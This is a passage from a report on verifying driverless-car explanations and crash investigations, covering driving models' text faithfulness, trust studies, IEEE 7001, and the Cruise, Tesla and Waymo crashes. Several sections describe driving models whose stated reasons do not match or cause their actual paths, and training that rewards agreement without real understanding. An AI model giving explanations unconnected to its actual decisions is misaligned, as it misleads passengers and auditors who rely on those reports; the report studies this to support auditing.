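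Zhang and colleagues also ran a version of the KAIST edit, forcing the decision to a different value. Commit2Drive's path followed the new decision at least 99% of the time, compared with 27% to 30% for MindDrive. This is strong evidence that Commit2Drive's decision shapes its path, and much better evidence than a low rate of mismatches alone. When the team trained the model without the extra decisions for each scene, mismatches rose from 2% to 25%.

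However, the binding covers only the plan at one instant. The car makes a new plan many times a second, and its later actions differed from the stated decision 52.4% of the time. For SimLingo, the model in the earlier safety case example, that figure was 21.0%, although its text disagreed with its plan 49.3% of the time. A passenger comparing the display with the car's motion would therefore trust SimLingo more, even though Commit2Drive's text is more closely tied to each plan.

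Commit2Drive also binds the car's path to its decision, but not to the reason for that decision. "Slow to 4 metres per second" may describe the plan faithfully even if the model chose it because of a shadow. The model receives a list of detected objects before it decides, but forcing the decision doesn't test which of them mattered. To test that, a tester would have to erase an object, such as a pedestrian, and see whether the decision changed. The design makes the reason easier to establish when an ordinary rule issues the decision. Zhang and colleagues connected a red-light rule to the same planner without retraining it, and a log of that rule would record the real reason for the stop command.

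So far the method handles speed but not steering, and only in simulation. The training makes mismatches rare but can't rule them out. The fixed rule could check for remaining mismatches while the car is driving, but the team did not use it that way in its tests.

### When text and path are both wrong

Training for consistency can stop a car from reporting that it is slowing while it speeds up, but it can't ensure that the car detects its surroundings correctly. Of the 50 statements that Yu, Feng and Elbaum set aside, 43 described the scene incorrectly. One cited a vehicle directly ahead that was in the next lane. Another, more dangerously, proposed nudging left to overtake while an oncoming car was in the opposite lane. A perfectly consistent model would have steered towards that car, and its explanation would have matched what it did.

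A mismatch between text and path is some warning that the path is unsafe. Among the 100 reliable statements, 27% of the paths that didn't match their text were unsafe, compared with 3% of those that did. But two of the nine unsafe paths matched their text, as did five of the 15 unsafe paths in a separate set from hazardous scenes. An alarm that sounds only when text and path disagree would miss these seven unsafe paths.

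A tighter link between the text and the car's path can even make the driving worse. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) shows a model whose text calls for a lane change where none is possible, and whose path follows the text. In another scene, the text is correct, but a path that follows it at full strength runs far ahead of where the human driver went. The paper's remedy is to adjust how strongly the text steers the path, from not at all to twice the normal amount. This may be good for safety, but the displayed reason explains less of what the car does whenever the system reduces the text's influence, so an auditor should ask for a log of that setting. Errors in ORION's text do little harm, but its text also explains little, which is the opposite of Alpamayo-1.5.

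*CausalDriveBench* tests whether models can identify which things in a scene affect the car. On the street with the van, the pedestrian stepping out affects the car now, a man waiting on the pavement might affect it in a moment, and a car parked across the road doesn't affect it. The benchmark has 7,285 questions about such differences, and guessing would score 45.8%. The best of 13 models, a general-purpose model, scored 70.6%. Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model built on the same underlying language model, scored 36.9%. Part of that gap may come from formatting, because the scoring program counted any answer it couldn't read as wrong.

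Among the four driving models that the researchers could match with a general-purpose counterpart, the losses were largest where training had rewarded reasoning for fitting the recorded path, and smallest where it had graded the answers separately. Four models are too few to be conclusive, but the result is a warning that a model rewarded for agreement between its text and its path can succeed without understanding the scene any better. Scores on the questions also had almost no correlation with the accuracy of the models' paths, so good driving on ordinary recordings is not evidence that a model's stated reasons are reliable.

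### Which models outsiders can test

All these results come from research models, mostly ones whose weights anyone can download. The KAIST team had to leave out three of those. OmniDrive doesn't use its text to plan its path, another model fills in the same template for every scene, and a third has no separate statement of its decision that the team could edit. Licence terms kept the Uber team from testing Alpamayo on the kind of real images it was trained on. NVIDIA has since released a larger successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, which may behave differently.

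Nobody outside the companies can run the full procedure on a commercial fleet, because editing the text requires grey-box access. A passenger can only compare the words on the display with what the car does next. ORION would do well in that comparison, even though text made up of one repeated word slowed it more than its own stated reasons did.

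## Publishing explanations that readers can check

No robotaxi operator appears to run a public dashboard that explains its cars' decisions. The prominent public dashboards, such as Waymo's, report miles and crashes. Someone who saw a driverless car brake beside a parked van cannot look up why it braked.

### What companies publish instead

Companies sometimes explain a single event after it has made the news. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) is about a car that hit a young pedestrian in Santa Monica on 23 January. Waymo contacted NHTSA the same day. According to Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem*, the child had minor injuries, and Waymo claimed that its car braked more quickly than a human driver likely would have.

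Readers can't check a comparison like that without knowing what kind of human driver the company assumed. On the street with the parked van, a driver who responds within half a second stops in time, but one who takes a second hits the pedestrian at 24 km/h, and one who takes 1.5 seconds hits her at full speed. A company could make the same stop look ordinary or exceptional by choosing which reaction time to compare it with.

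Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) used a simulation to argue that the company's software would have avoided a collision with a motorcyclist that happened while a test driver was in control. To check this, readers would need the recording of the incident and the software.

Passengers get a little more information from a screen, where Waymo (2024) invites them to follow the car's route and what it detects. Google Design's *Trusting driverless cars* describes the screen as a way to reassure riders that they are in the right car and that it is heading to the right place. But a picture of detected objects doesn't show which of them made the car brake.

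Other publications describe in general terms how a company works. In August 2026, Zoox published its safety case framework, which describes how its engineers look for hazards and decide whether a software update is safe to release. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) points out that this is not independent certification, though it gives outside experts something concrete to criticise. Semafor's *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* covers a similar release about the design of Waymo's models. Neither company explained individual stops in these documents.

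Cars that narrate their own driving exist mainly in research. *What's Happening* (2025) describes a system that combines a map, a bird's-eye view and text with a language model that talks to the passenger. The system raised trust, but the study used a simulator and most participants came from universities.

The crash reports that companies must file aren't a substitute for published explanations. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* reviews reports on 45 crashes. One crash involved a cat and set off an airbag, and the report had too little information to judge whether the car should have detected the cat earlier.

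### How much people trust the cars

*America meets the self-driving car*, by Batur and Pendyala, reports a survey of 8,567 US adults in February and March 2026. About 25% said they would be comfortable riding alone in a self-driving car. The figure was 72% among those who had already ridden in one and 21% among everyone else. Taking a ride may build more trust than anything a company publishes, but people who were already comfortable are also more likely to take one.

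Other surveys found similar distrust. Most of the 1,280 Los Angeles County residents in *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) were sceptical of the cars' safety, and YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found 73% of Britons uneasy. According to Kelley Blue Book's *Survey*, the motoring organisation AAA found that 13% of Americans would trust a self-driving car in 2025, up from 9% a year earlier but below the 15% of 2022. AAA's survey had 888 respondents and a margin of error of 4.4 points, so the drop from 15% to 13% may be noise.

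YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* reports that Americans' impression of Waymo worsened in 2026 even as more of them considered using it. Three-quarters of Batur and Pendyala's respondents wanted communities to have a say in how AI is used in transport, and those who had ridden in a self-driving car were no less likely to want this.

### What explanations do to trust

A company might publish explanations to raise these numbers, but higher trust is good only if the car's performance justifies it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) calls trust calibrated when people's judgements and reliance match what the system can do in the conditions they meet. An experiment therefore has to show what happens when an explanation is wrong or empty, as well as whether explanations make people feel better.

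Early studies mostly compared giving an explanation with giving none. *From the Head or the Heart?* (2021) reviews several in which explaining a manoeuvre beforehand raised trust, and one, about forced moral choices, in which explanations made no difference.

In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) tested wrong explanations by showing 232 people in the United States videos of a simulated car that always drove correctly. Each person saw nine scenes in three versions that differed only in the explanation. When the car braked for a pedestrian, the accurate version was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road". The second version wrongly gave a cyclist as the reason, and the third also gave the wrong action, merging right.

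| Average rating | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong reason and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in its driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take over | 37% | 24% | 16% |

People rated the driving itself lower, although it was identical. Most of that drop came from the wrong reason alone. The participants were young (average age 23.6), and seeing all three versions of each scene probably made the errors stand out. The experiment also had no version without an explanation, so it can't show whether a wrong explanation is worse than none.

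People seem to rate false explanations lower, but here they could see that the explanation called a pedestrian a cyclist. The researchers wrote all the explanations, so none came from the software that drove the car. They counted an explanation as accurate if it fitted the scene. A driving model whose text fitted the scene would have received the highest ratings too, even if the text had no influence on the car's path.

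*A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) compared vague explanations with specific ones. Each of 39 people took three virtual-reality rides of about four minutes each. The car gave specific explanations on two of the rides. On one ride, one of the 22 explanations misidentified something, such as calling a car a van, and on the other, 12 of 24 did. On the third ride, the explanations were too vague to reveal any mistakes, calling a red light a "traffic sign" and a pedestrian a "road user". The car obeyed the rules and avoided collisions on every ride.

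On a seven-point scale, people's sense of safety averaged 4.93 with the mostly correct explanations, 4.89 with the vague ones and 3.86 with the half-wrong ones. Anxiety was about the same with the mostly correct and vague explanations (2.79 and 2.81) and rose to 3.93 with the half-wrong ones. According to the paper's abstract, vague explanations made people feel less safe, but a difference of 0.04 points doesn't support that. A company whose software often misidentifies things could keep passengers nearly as calm by giving vague explanations as by fixing the software.

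Research outside driving suggests that the mere presence of an explanation can raise confidence. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which people took explanations as a general sign of competence instead of judging their content. It also cites a study of brain scans in which fluent explanations from GPT-4 led people to defer to it even when its recommendation was wrong. However, *From Black Box to Transparency* lists studies in which explanations had no significant effect on trust.

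Explanations given after a failure deserve particular suspicion. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), a robot's behaviour cut people's average trust score from about 8 to below 5. By the end, the score recovered to 7.89 among those who heard an explanation and 6.21 among the rest. If the same holds for cars, a well-written statement after a crash could restore trust whether or not the company has fixed the fault.

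Newer work on cars hasn't settled whether people would notice false information. For *Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Tanevska, Kumar and colleagues showed 206 drivers either a sparse or a detailed display. In one scene, the car slowed to 20 km/h for no visible reason, and then a school appeared from behind trees. *I don't like things where I do not have control* (2025), which seems to report early results from the same study, found that both the scene and the amount of information affected trust. The study compared more information with less and did not test false information.

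Readers of a website are less able to catch a wrong explanation than any of these participants, because they never saw the street. They can do so only if the page gives them something to compare the explanation with.

### Who picks the events

A company that picks its own examples can mislead readers even if every entry it publishes is true. Suppose its cars brake hard 1,000 times in a month and handle 100 of these events badly. If the company publishes 50 of the other 900, readers will see no mistakes. A random sample of 50 would include about five badly handled events on average, and the chance that it would include none is about 1 in 200.

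The company must not be able to influence which logs are drawn. It could publish a fingerprint of every log, as described earlier, and then use the numbers from a later public lottery to choose which ones to open. It could still leave an event off the list beforehand, so an auditor with access to the fleet's records should count the events again.

The rule for what counts as an event matters as much as how events are drawn. A list of hard braking would include the stop beside the van, but not a car that passed 20 centimetres from the pedestrian at full speed. It would also leave out cars that stand still when they shouldn't. *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* (Yarin and Anand, 2026) describes a Waymo that delayed an ambulance during the response to a mass shooting in Austin, until a police officer climbed in and moved the car. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's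 *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* already lists such events. It would judge operators on unplanned stops, obstruction of first responders and vehicles that staff had to retrieve, as well as on collisions.

Outsiders can test the list against records the company didn't select. The AI Incident Database's *Waymo passengers*, for example, has an entry on robotaxis that allegedly worsened gridlock during a San Francisco power cut. If the company's list had no unplanned stops for that day, it would be incomplete.

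A record of a single event also can't show how common such events are, which people ask about after a fright. In *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (2025), one participant asked, "Is this sort of near-crash a common occurrence with these vehicles?" Each entry should therefore include a count of similar events.

### What IEEE 7001 asks for

The engineering association IEEE offers a free standard for the transparency of autonomous systems, IEEE 7001 (IEEE, 2022). It sets separate levels of transparency for users, safety certifiers, accident investigators, expert advisers in legal cases and the general public (IEEE SA, *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*).

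The 2021 draft standard described in *IEEE P7001*, by Winfield, Booth and colleagues, defines transparency as information that is honest, meaningful to the person receiving it and "relevant to the causes of some action, decision or behavior". If a car brakes, a reason that fits the scene but had nothing to do with the braking would not meet this definition.

The levels themselves are easier to satisfy. For users of robots, level 1 requires a manual and level 3 requires a "why did you just do that?" function. Investigators get a time-stamped log of sensor inputs and the machine's outputs at level 2, its high-level decisions at level 3 and the reasons for those decisions at level 4. For the public, the levels start with the machine identifying itself as autonomous and go on to information about the data it records. An assessor checks whether each feature is demonstrably present. A car that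 answered every question with a fluent explanation would have the level 3 function, but the levels, as *IEEE P7001* summarises them, don't include a test of whether the explanation gives the real reason.

A system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so a user manual could be enough. Winfield and colleagues warn that simply calling a system compliant would mislead people, and they want the level stated for each group. An operator could use the standard for a dashboard by building the level 4 log for investigators and publishing part of it.

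### One stop, two entries

A weak entry for the street with the parked van might read: "One of our cars recently met a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van. It recognised her at once and slowed smoothly, faster than a human could have." An outsider can't verify any of this because the entry doesn't include the date, footage or software version, or describe the human driver the car is compared with. It also doesn't explain why the company chose this stop.

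A strong entry, again with invented details, might look like this:

| Line | Content | Can an outsider verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | A public lottery picked this stop from 412 listed events in September | The draw, yes; that the list is complete, no |
| Setting | Northern district, weekday afternoon, dry road, inside the ODD | Partly, from weather records and the published ODD |
| Footage | Six seconds from the front camera, with people blurred | The scene, yes |
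| Motion | 29 km/h; braked about 0.5 seconds after she came into view; stopped about 2 metres short | Roughly, by timing the footage |
| Software | Release 14.2, since replaced | No |
| Remote help | None before the stop; staff later approved a route around the van | No |
| Stated reason | "Slowing for a pedestrian emerging from behind the van" | That it fits the scene, yes; that it caused the braking, no |
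| Test of the cause | With her erased from the images, the car kept its speed in 20 of 20 reruns | No; a named auditor repeated the test |
| Test of the text | A contradictory sentence moved the path no more than a paraphrase did | No; a named auditor repeated the test |
| Similar events | 37 that month; in one, the car stopped with under 50 centimetres to spare | No |
| Appeal | Fingerprint of the full log, which the auditor will open on a reasoned request | That nobody has altered the log since, yes, once it is open |

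Readers can also check some figures against each other. A car travelling at 29 km/h that takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 8.7 metres to stop, so the pedestrian must have been nearly 11 metres away when she came into view. If the footage shows her 6 metres away, something in the entry is wrong.

The two tests showed that the pedestrian caused the braking but the sentence about her didn't, so the company should label the sentence a caption. Without that label, readers would assume that the car had reported its reasoning.

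Readers still have to rely on the company or the auditor for most lines in the strong entry, but its lines are specific enough for the log to disprove them if they are wrong. For example, the log could disprove "braked about 0.5 seconds after she came into view", whereas "recognised her at once" is vague enough to fit almost any log.

An explanation can be more precise than the evidence supports. Reporting a response time of 0.483 seconds would imply that someone knows to the millisecond when the pedestrian became visible, but her foot, shoulder and face came into view at different moments. Reporting "94% explanation accuracy" would be worse, because an average over thousands of scenes doesn't establish why the car made this particular stop.

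### Bystanders and people who provoke the car

Blurring faces doesn't always hide who people are, and a child hit near a school is easy to identify from local news. The strong entry therefore gives only a district and part of a day, which makes it harder to verify. For sensitive events, the company could publish a diagram instead of the footage, but readers would then also have to rely on the auditor to confirm that the diagram matches the scene.

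Explanations could also help people who want to stop or bully the car. *Waymo*, in the AI Incident Database, records that two men blocked a robotaxi in San Francisco in September 2024 and demanded the contact details of the woman inside. In another case in the database, a Waymo reportedly stayed put while vandals smashed it with a passenger on board. About one in five of Batur and Pendyala's respondents said they would be more willing to cross in front of a self-driving car than a human-driven one.

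People who want to obstruct the cars already know that they stop for pedestrians, so publishing this adds little risk. Details such as how long a blocked car waits before it calls for help, or which harmless object makes it freeze, would be more useful to them. A single entry reveals little about such limits, but someone could work them out from hundreds of exact distances and times. Rounding the figures and publishing only a sample makes this harder. If an entry exposes a weakness that anyone on the pavement could exploit, the company has a good reason to delay publishing it until the cars are fixed, provided that the auditor holds the entry in the meantime and the public list shows that it exists.

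## Reconstructing the decision behind a crash

When a car stops safely beside a van, finding out why can wait. After a collision it can't, because the evidence is on the car's computers and the company's servers, and either may delete it automatically. Suppose the car on the street with the parked van takes 0.9 seconds to respond instead of 0.5, and hits the pedestrian at 21 km/h. To find out why, an investigator should work in this order:

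1. Preserve the logs before anyone switches the car's computers back on.
2. Establish who has held each copy since the crash.
3. Align the sensor, planning and control records on one timeline.
4. Replay the sensor data through the software version that was driving.
5. Change one factor at a time and see whether the decision changes.

### From the recorder to a timeline

The event data recorder in an ordinary car keeps a few seconds of speed, brake and accelerator readings from around a crash. These could show that the car braked late, but not what the software had detected. A self-driving car can also log camera images, laser scans, detected objects, their predicted movements, planned paths and commands to the brakes. This is too much data to send by radio straight away, so the car may send a short clip and store the rest until someone collects it at the depot.

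When a computer deletes a file, it usually just marks the space as free, and the data survive until something overwrites them. Switching the computer on can start an update that overwrites them, so investigators copy the storage without starting the system and work on the copy. They also need the map, the software version, recordings of what remote staff saw, and footage from nearby buildings.

A list of who held the logs shows who had the chance to change them. If the company published a fingerprint of the log on the day of the crash, as described earlier, the investigator can rule out later changes.

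Each of the car's computers may have its own clock, so the investigator aligns their records using an event that appears in all of them, such as the jolt of the impact. At 30 km/h, an error of a tenth of a second misplaces the car by 0.8 metres. The aligned records might show that the detector registered the pedestrian after 0.3 seconds and the planner ordered braking after 0.4, but the brakes engaged only after 0.9. The fault would then lie in the brakes, not the driving policy. Control records can also distinguish the driver's actions from the software's. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, found that the driver in a fatal Texas crash had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

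### Why a replay may not repeat the decision

In the simplest replay, the investigator feeds the recorded sensor data into the same software and compares the planned path with the one in the log. The two can differ even if nobody has changed the software or the log. A driving computer adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in whatever order its processors finish, and rounding makes the result depend on that order. In a common number format with about seven significant digits, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 comes to 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 comes to 1. The errors are normally tiny, but they can change a decision that is close to a threshold. The log may also contain compressed images where the car used raw ones, and a replay that starts ten seconds before the crash lacks any information the software had stored from earlier.

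One replay is weak evidence. If the car responds late in 98 of 100 replays, the software reliably reproduces the fault. If it responds late in only three, either the original decision was close to a threshold or the replay is missing something that affected it.

Recorded data are also of little use once the car departs from what it did in the recording. A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared is 3.5 metres behind its recorded position after one second, so the recorded images show the street from the wrong place. From then on a simulator has to generate the images, and the result depends on how realistic they are.

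The last step may not produce a single cause. Suppose the late response needed both rain on the lens and the pedestrian's dark coat. Removing either one would restore the normal response, so both count equally as causes. If instead either one was enough by itself, removing only the rain would not change the response, and an investigator who stopped there would wrongly conclude that rain didn't matter.

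An end-to-end network's log has no readable intermediate steps, so these experiments may be the only way to find a reason for what the network did. Even a perfect replay repeats the decision without explaining it. If the model also wrote an explanation, that explanation is a claim to test with the edits described earlier.

### Cruise in San Francisco, October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan crossed Market Street side by side. A pedestrian had entered the crosswalk ahead against the signal and stopped in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car, which ran over her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Cruise (2024) later filed two outside reports with California's Public Utilities Commission, one by the engineering firm Exponent on what the car did and one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on what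 the company told officials.

Exponent aligned the records to the moment the Cruise car touched the pedestrian:

| Seconds from contact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph; the Cruise car, at 17.6 mph, predicts that neither will enter its lane |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.3 | The software classifies her correctly for the last time |
| −0.25 | It starts to brake and steer right because something is in the way |
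| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| +1.8 | It stops for less than a tenth of a second, then moves forward |
| +5.8 | A mismatch between its wheels triggers an immediate stop |
| +8.8 | It comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet |

The car had separate modules and fixed rules for what to do after a collision, so Exponent could trace why it moved again. Just before the impact, the laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software had lost track of her actual position and classed the collision as a side impact. A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, but after this one the rules required the car to pull over in the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge wrong, so it rejected the spot and drove on. It eventually stopped because one wheel was turning differently from the others,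 which it treated as a malfunction. A side camera showed her lower legs the whole time, but the software never tracked them.

Exponent calls the mistaken classification of the collision as a side impact the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. This ranking is a matter of judgement, because Exponent also says that correcting either error would probably have kept the car still. Rerunning the software with one error corrected at a time would test that claim. The public version of the report describes interviews, frame-by-frame review and stopping calculations, but no such rerun.

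The records reveal less about why the car didn't slow down when the Nissan hit her. A neural network predicted where other road users would go. Its output shows that it predicted nobody would be in the car's lane, but not why it made that prediction.

Cruise controlled the evidence from the first night. It gave police a 14-second clip that ended before the dragging, and in exchange the police let Cruise take the car away instead of impounding it. The full 45-second video from nine cameras was ready at 2:14 a.m., but no one at Cruise was notified until 6:28. By then an engineer had worked out from remote-assistance data that the car had moved with the pedestrian beneath it.

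More than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged a pedestrian before the company briefed officials later that day. Staff planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself", and did not point out the dragging to NHTSA or the DMV. In three meetings, poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. NHTSA received a copy within hours, but journalists saw only a version that ended before the Cruise car reached the pedestrian.

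Quinn Emanuel reviewed over 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. It did not interview the regulators, and it could not determine for certain which video the DMV had seen. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Cruise had also laid off 24% of its staff in December. Some former workers declined to talk or didn't reply, including two remote operators who, according to a colleague's notes, had noticed the car moving after the impact. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients included Cruise's owner, General Motors, and that the report does not mention GM's internal discussions. Federal prosecutors later took a harsher view,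 and in November 2024 Cruise admitted to filing a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

Exponent inspected the car and examined its data, which readers of a crash narrative cannot do. But Cruise supplied the data, and Exponent says it cannot guarantee that they were complete. Legal pressure produced both reports. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, Cruise hired the law firm the next day, and a judge at the utilities commission later ordered Cruise to submit the firm's findings. Whole pages of the engineering report are still redacted.

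### Benavides v. Tesla

The plaintiffs in *Benavides v. Tesla* had to find the crash data themselves. The car was a 2019 Model S with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that requires the driver to watch the road. On 25 April 2019, in Key Largo, Florida, the driver, George McGee, bent down to look for his phone while the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

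After a crash, a Tesla packs its Autopilot data into a file called a snapshot and sends it to the company, which spreads the contents across its servers. The *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) explains that staff can look up the data by computer ID or trip ID. When the plaintiffs requested crash data in 2023, Tesla searched for both IDs, found nothing and concluded that the car had never sent the file.

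Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that Tesla's servers confirmed receiving the snapshot moments after the crash, and that the car then marked its own copy for deletion. Two months later, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data were corrupted. The technician later said he had never switched on the computer holding the snapshot, but Tesla withdrew his account after finding evidence that contradicted it.

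The Florida Highway Patrol still had the computers in 2024, and the plaintiffs obtained them that August. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it contained. The plaintiffs' expert, a hacker known online as greentheonly, objected that this could destroy the evidence, and the two sides agreed to let him extract the data instead. Working from a forensic copy, he found the snapshot data within minutes, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it.

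He used the data to make a video of what the car had detected. The car registered a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, while planning a path straight through the place where the couple stood. Tesla's lawyer argued that the video showed McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching. The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that it showed the system had failed to warn him.

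At 62 mph, a car covers 170 feet in under two seconds. If it had braked at 7 metres per second squared from that distance, it would still have hit the SUV at about 15 mph. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to respond to a warning at that point would have hit it at about 56 mph. But the plaintiffs also argued before trial that the radar had detected the SUV from over 350 feet, and a warning then would have let the same driver stop in time. The log can show when each sensor detected something, but not whether a radar echo should have been enough to trigger a warning, which is a question about the system's design.

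In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists $42.6 million in compensation for the two victims and $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported Tesla in a July brief, *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), arguing that McGee overrode the safety features by accelerating and that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

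Outsiders could verify more in this case than in Cruise's, because the plaintiffs' expert opened the raw file. But they largely have to take Tesla's word for why it failed to find its own copy. Bloom ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs because it had been negligent, but was not persuaded that it had deliberately hidden the data or tried to destroy it.

The plaintiffs succeeded because the police had kept the computers for five years. If Tesla had held the only copy, the power to demand evidence in a lawsuit would not have been enough. That success may be hard to repeat, since greentheonly says Tesla has tightened access and he couldn't extract the data from a similar crash today. A robotaxi's operator usually owns both the car and the servers, so police should secure the computers before releasing the car.

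### Waymo in Santa Monica, January 2026

In the Santa Monica crash mentioned earlier, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school on the morning of 23 January 2026. Waymo said that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that a "fully attentive human driver" would have hit her at about 14 mph. It said the 14 mph figure came from a peer-reviewed model. The description fits NIEON, which Waymo's researchers developed to model an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the hazard. NIEON's response time depends on how quickly evidence of a conflict appears in the scene.

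The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives preliminary findings from 3 March, based partly on footage from a school surveillance camera. The girl got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign and ran across the road between that car and the SUV ahead. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) had described the SUV as double-parked. The difference matters because a line of cars outside a school at drop-off time is a clear sign that children may appear.

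The NTSB also puts the Waymo's speed at 17 mph and confirms that it braked. Its preliminary findings include neither the 6 mph impact speed Waymo reported nor the company's 14 mph estimate for a human driver, so both figures are so far only Waymo's claims. Investigators could check the impact speed by using the school's video to time the car between fixed points. No recording can confirm the estimate for a human driver, because it comes from a model.

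The crash happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph one. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* concludes that the car was probably speeding moments earlier. That is plausible, but the car could also have sped up after leaving the 15 mph zone, since accelerating gently from 15 to 17 mph takes only about 20 feet. The car's speed log would show whether it exceeded 15 mph in that zone.

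Waymo had to report the crash to NHTSA under the federal reporting order, and NHTSA opened an investigation the day it received the report. The agency is examining whether the car was cautious enough for its surroundings and how it behaved after the impact. The NTSB, which can subpoena records, is also investigating but has not yet determined the probable cause. Waymo and the local police are parties to the NTSB investigation.

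### The imagined driver

Koopman expects people to compare robotaxis with humans one incident at a time, because society will demand it. The result depends on which human they imagine. If a car travels at speed v, first has a view of the child at distance D, takes t seconds to respond and then brakes at rate a, it hits her at speed u, where

u² = v² − 2a(D − vt)

With braking at 7 metres per second squared, the difference between Waymo's 6 mph and the model's 14 mph comes from braking just 0.3 seconds later. Suppose the Waymo took 0.5 seconds to respond. It would then have been about 7.4 metres from the point of impact when the girl came into view, and the modelled human would have taken 0.8 seconds. Other drivers starting from the same distance would have done as follows:

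| Speed before braking | Responds in 0.5 s | 0.8 s | 1.0 s | 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | Hits at 22 mph | 25 mph | 25 mph | 25 mph |
| 17 mph | Hits at 6 mph | 14 mph | 17 mph | 17 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops | 9 mph | 13 mph | 15 mph |
| 12 mph | Stops | Stops | 1 mph | 12 mph |

Waymo doesn't seem to have compared its car with an unusually slow driver to make the car look better. Exponent cites research in which attentive drivers took 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond even to hazards they expected. At 17 mph, neither such a driver nor a distracted one would have braked before hitting the girl.

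The assumption about speed is much more favourable to Waymo. A human "in this same situation" presumably starts at 17 mph, so the comparison covers only reactions and ignores that careful drivers also slow down before a child appears. A driver who had slowed to 12 mph because of the queue would have stopped in time with the modelled human's reactions. This calculation may understate the benefit of going slower. The girl was running from the car's left and it hit her near its right headlight, so she had almost cleared its path, and a car arriving slightly later might have missed her.

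Waymo could fairly reply that, after any crash, a critic can imagine a driver who was going slowly enough to avoid it, and that many real drivers would have been going faster than 17 mph. Investigators could settle this by using the school's camera to record the speeds of a few hundred human drivers passing the same queue on other mornings. They could then calculate the outcome for each speed, over a realistic range of reaction times, to estimate the share of drivers who would have done better than the Waymo.

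The Cruise comparison has a problem with its arithmetic as well as its assumptions. Exponent assumed that a driver would take 2.0 to 3.0 seconds to respond to the Nissan's collision and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake to a stop. That total exceeds the 2.9 seconds the Cruise car took to reach the pedestrian, so Exponent concluded that a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too. But the Cruise car hardly braked in that time, and a car that brakes takes longer to cover the same distance. Exponent's own stopping calculation shows that braking 0.78 seconds before contact would have been enough, which leaves a driver about 2.1 seconds to respond. A driver at the fast end of Exponent's range would just have stopped in time, though drivers in most of the range would still have hit her.

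By the same figures, software that ordered braking within two seconds of the Nissan's collision would have stopped the car in time. This casts doubt on Exponent's statement that the crash might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to that collision.

Judging what happened after the impact does not require a reaction-time model. Exponent found that an alert driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking what had happened.

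## Keeping the findings valid after changes

A crash investigator replays the sensor data through the software version the car was running when it crashed, but by the time the findings come out, the cars on the street usually run a newer one. Test results and crash rates have the same problem, since they apply to the software that produced them, in the ODD where the cars drove, with the remote staff and procedures the company had then. If any of these changes, somebody has to work out which findings still hold.

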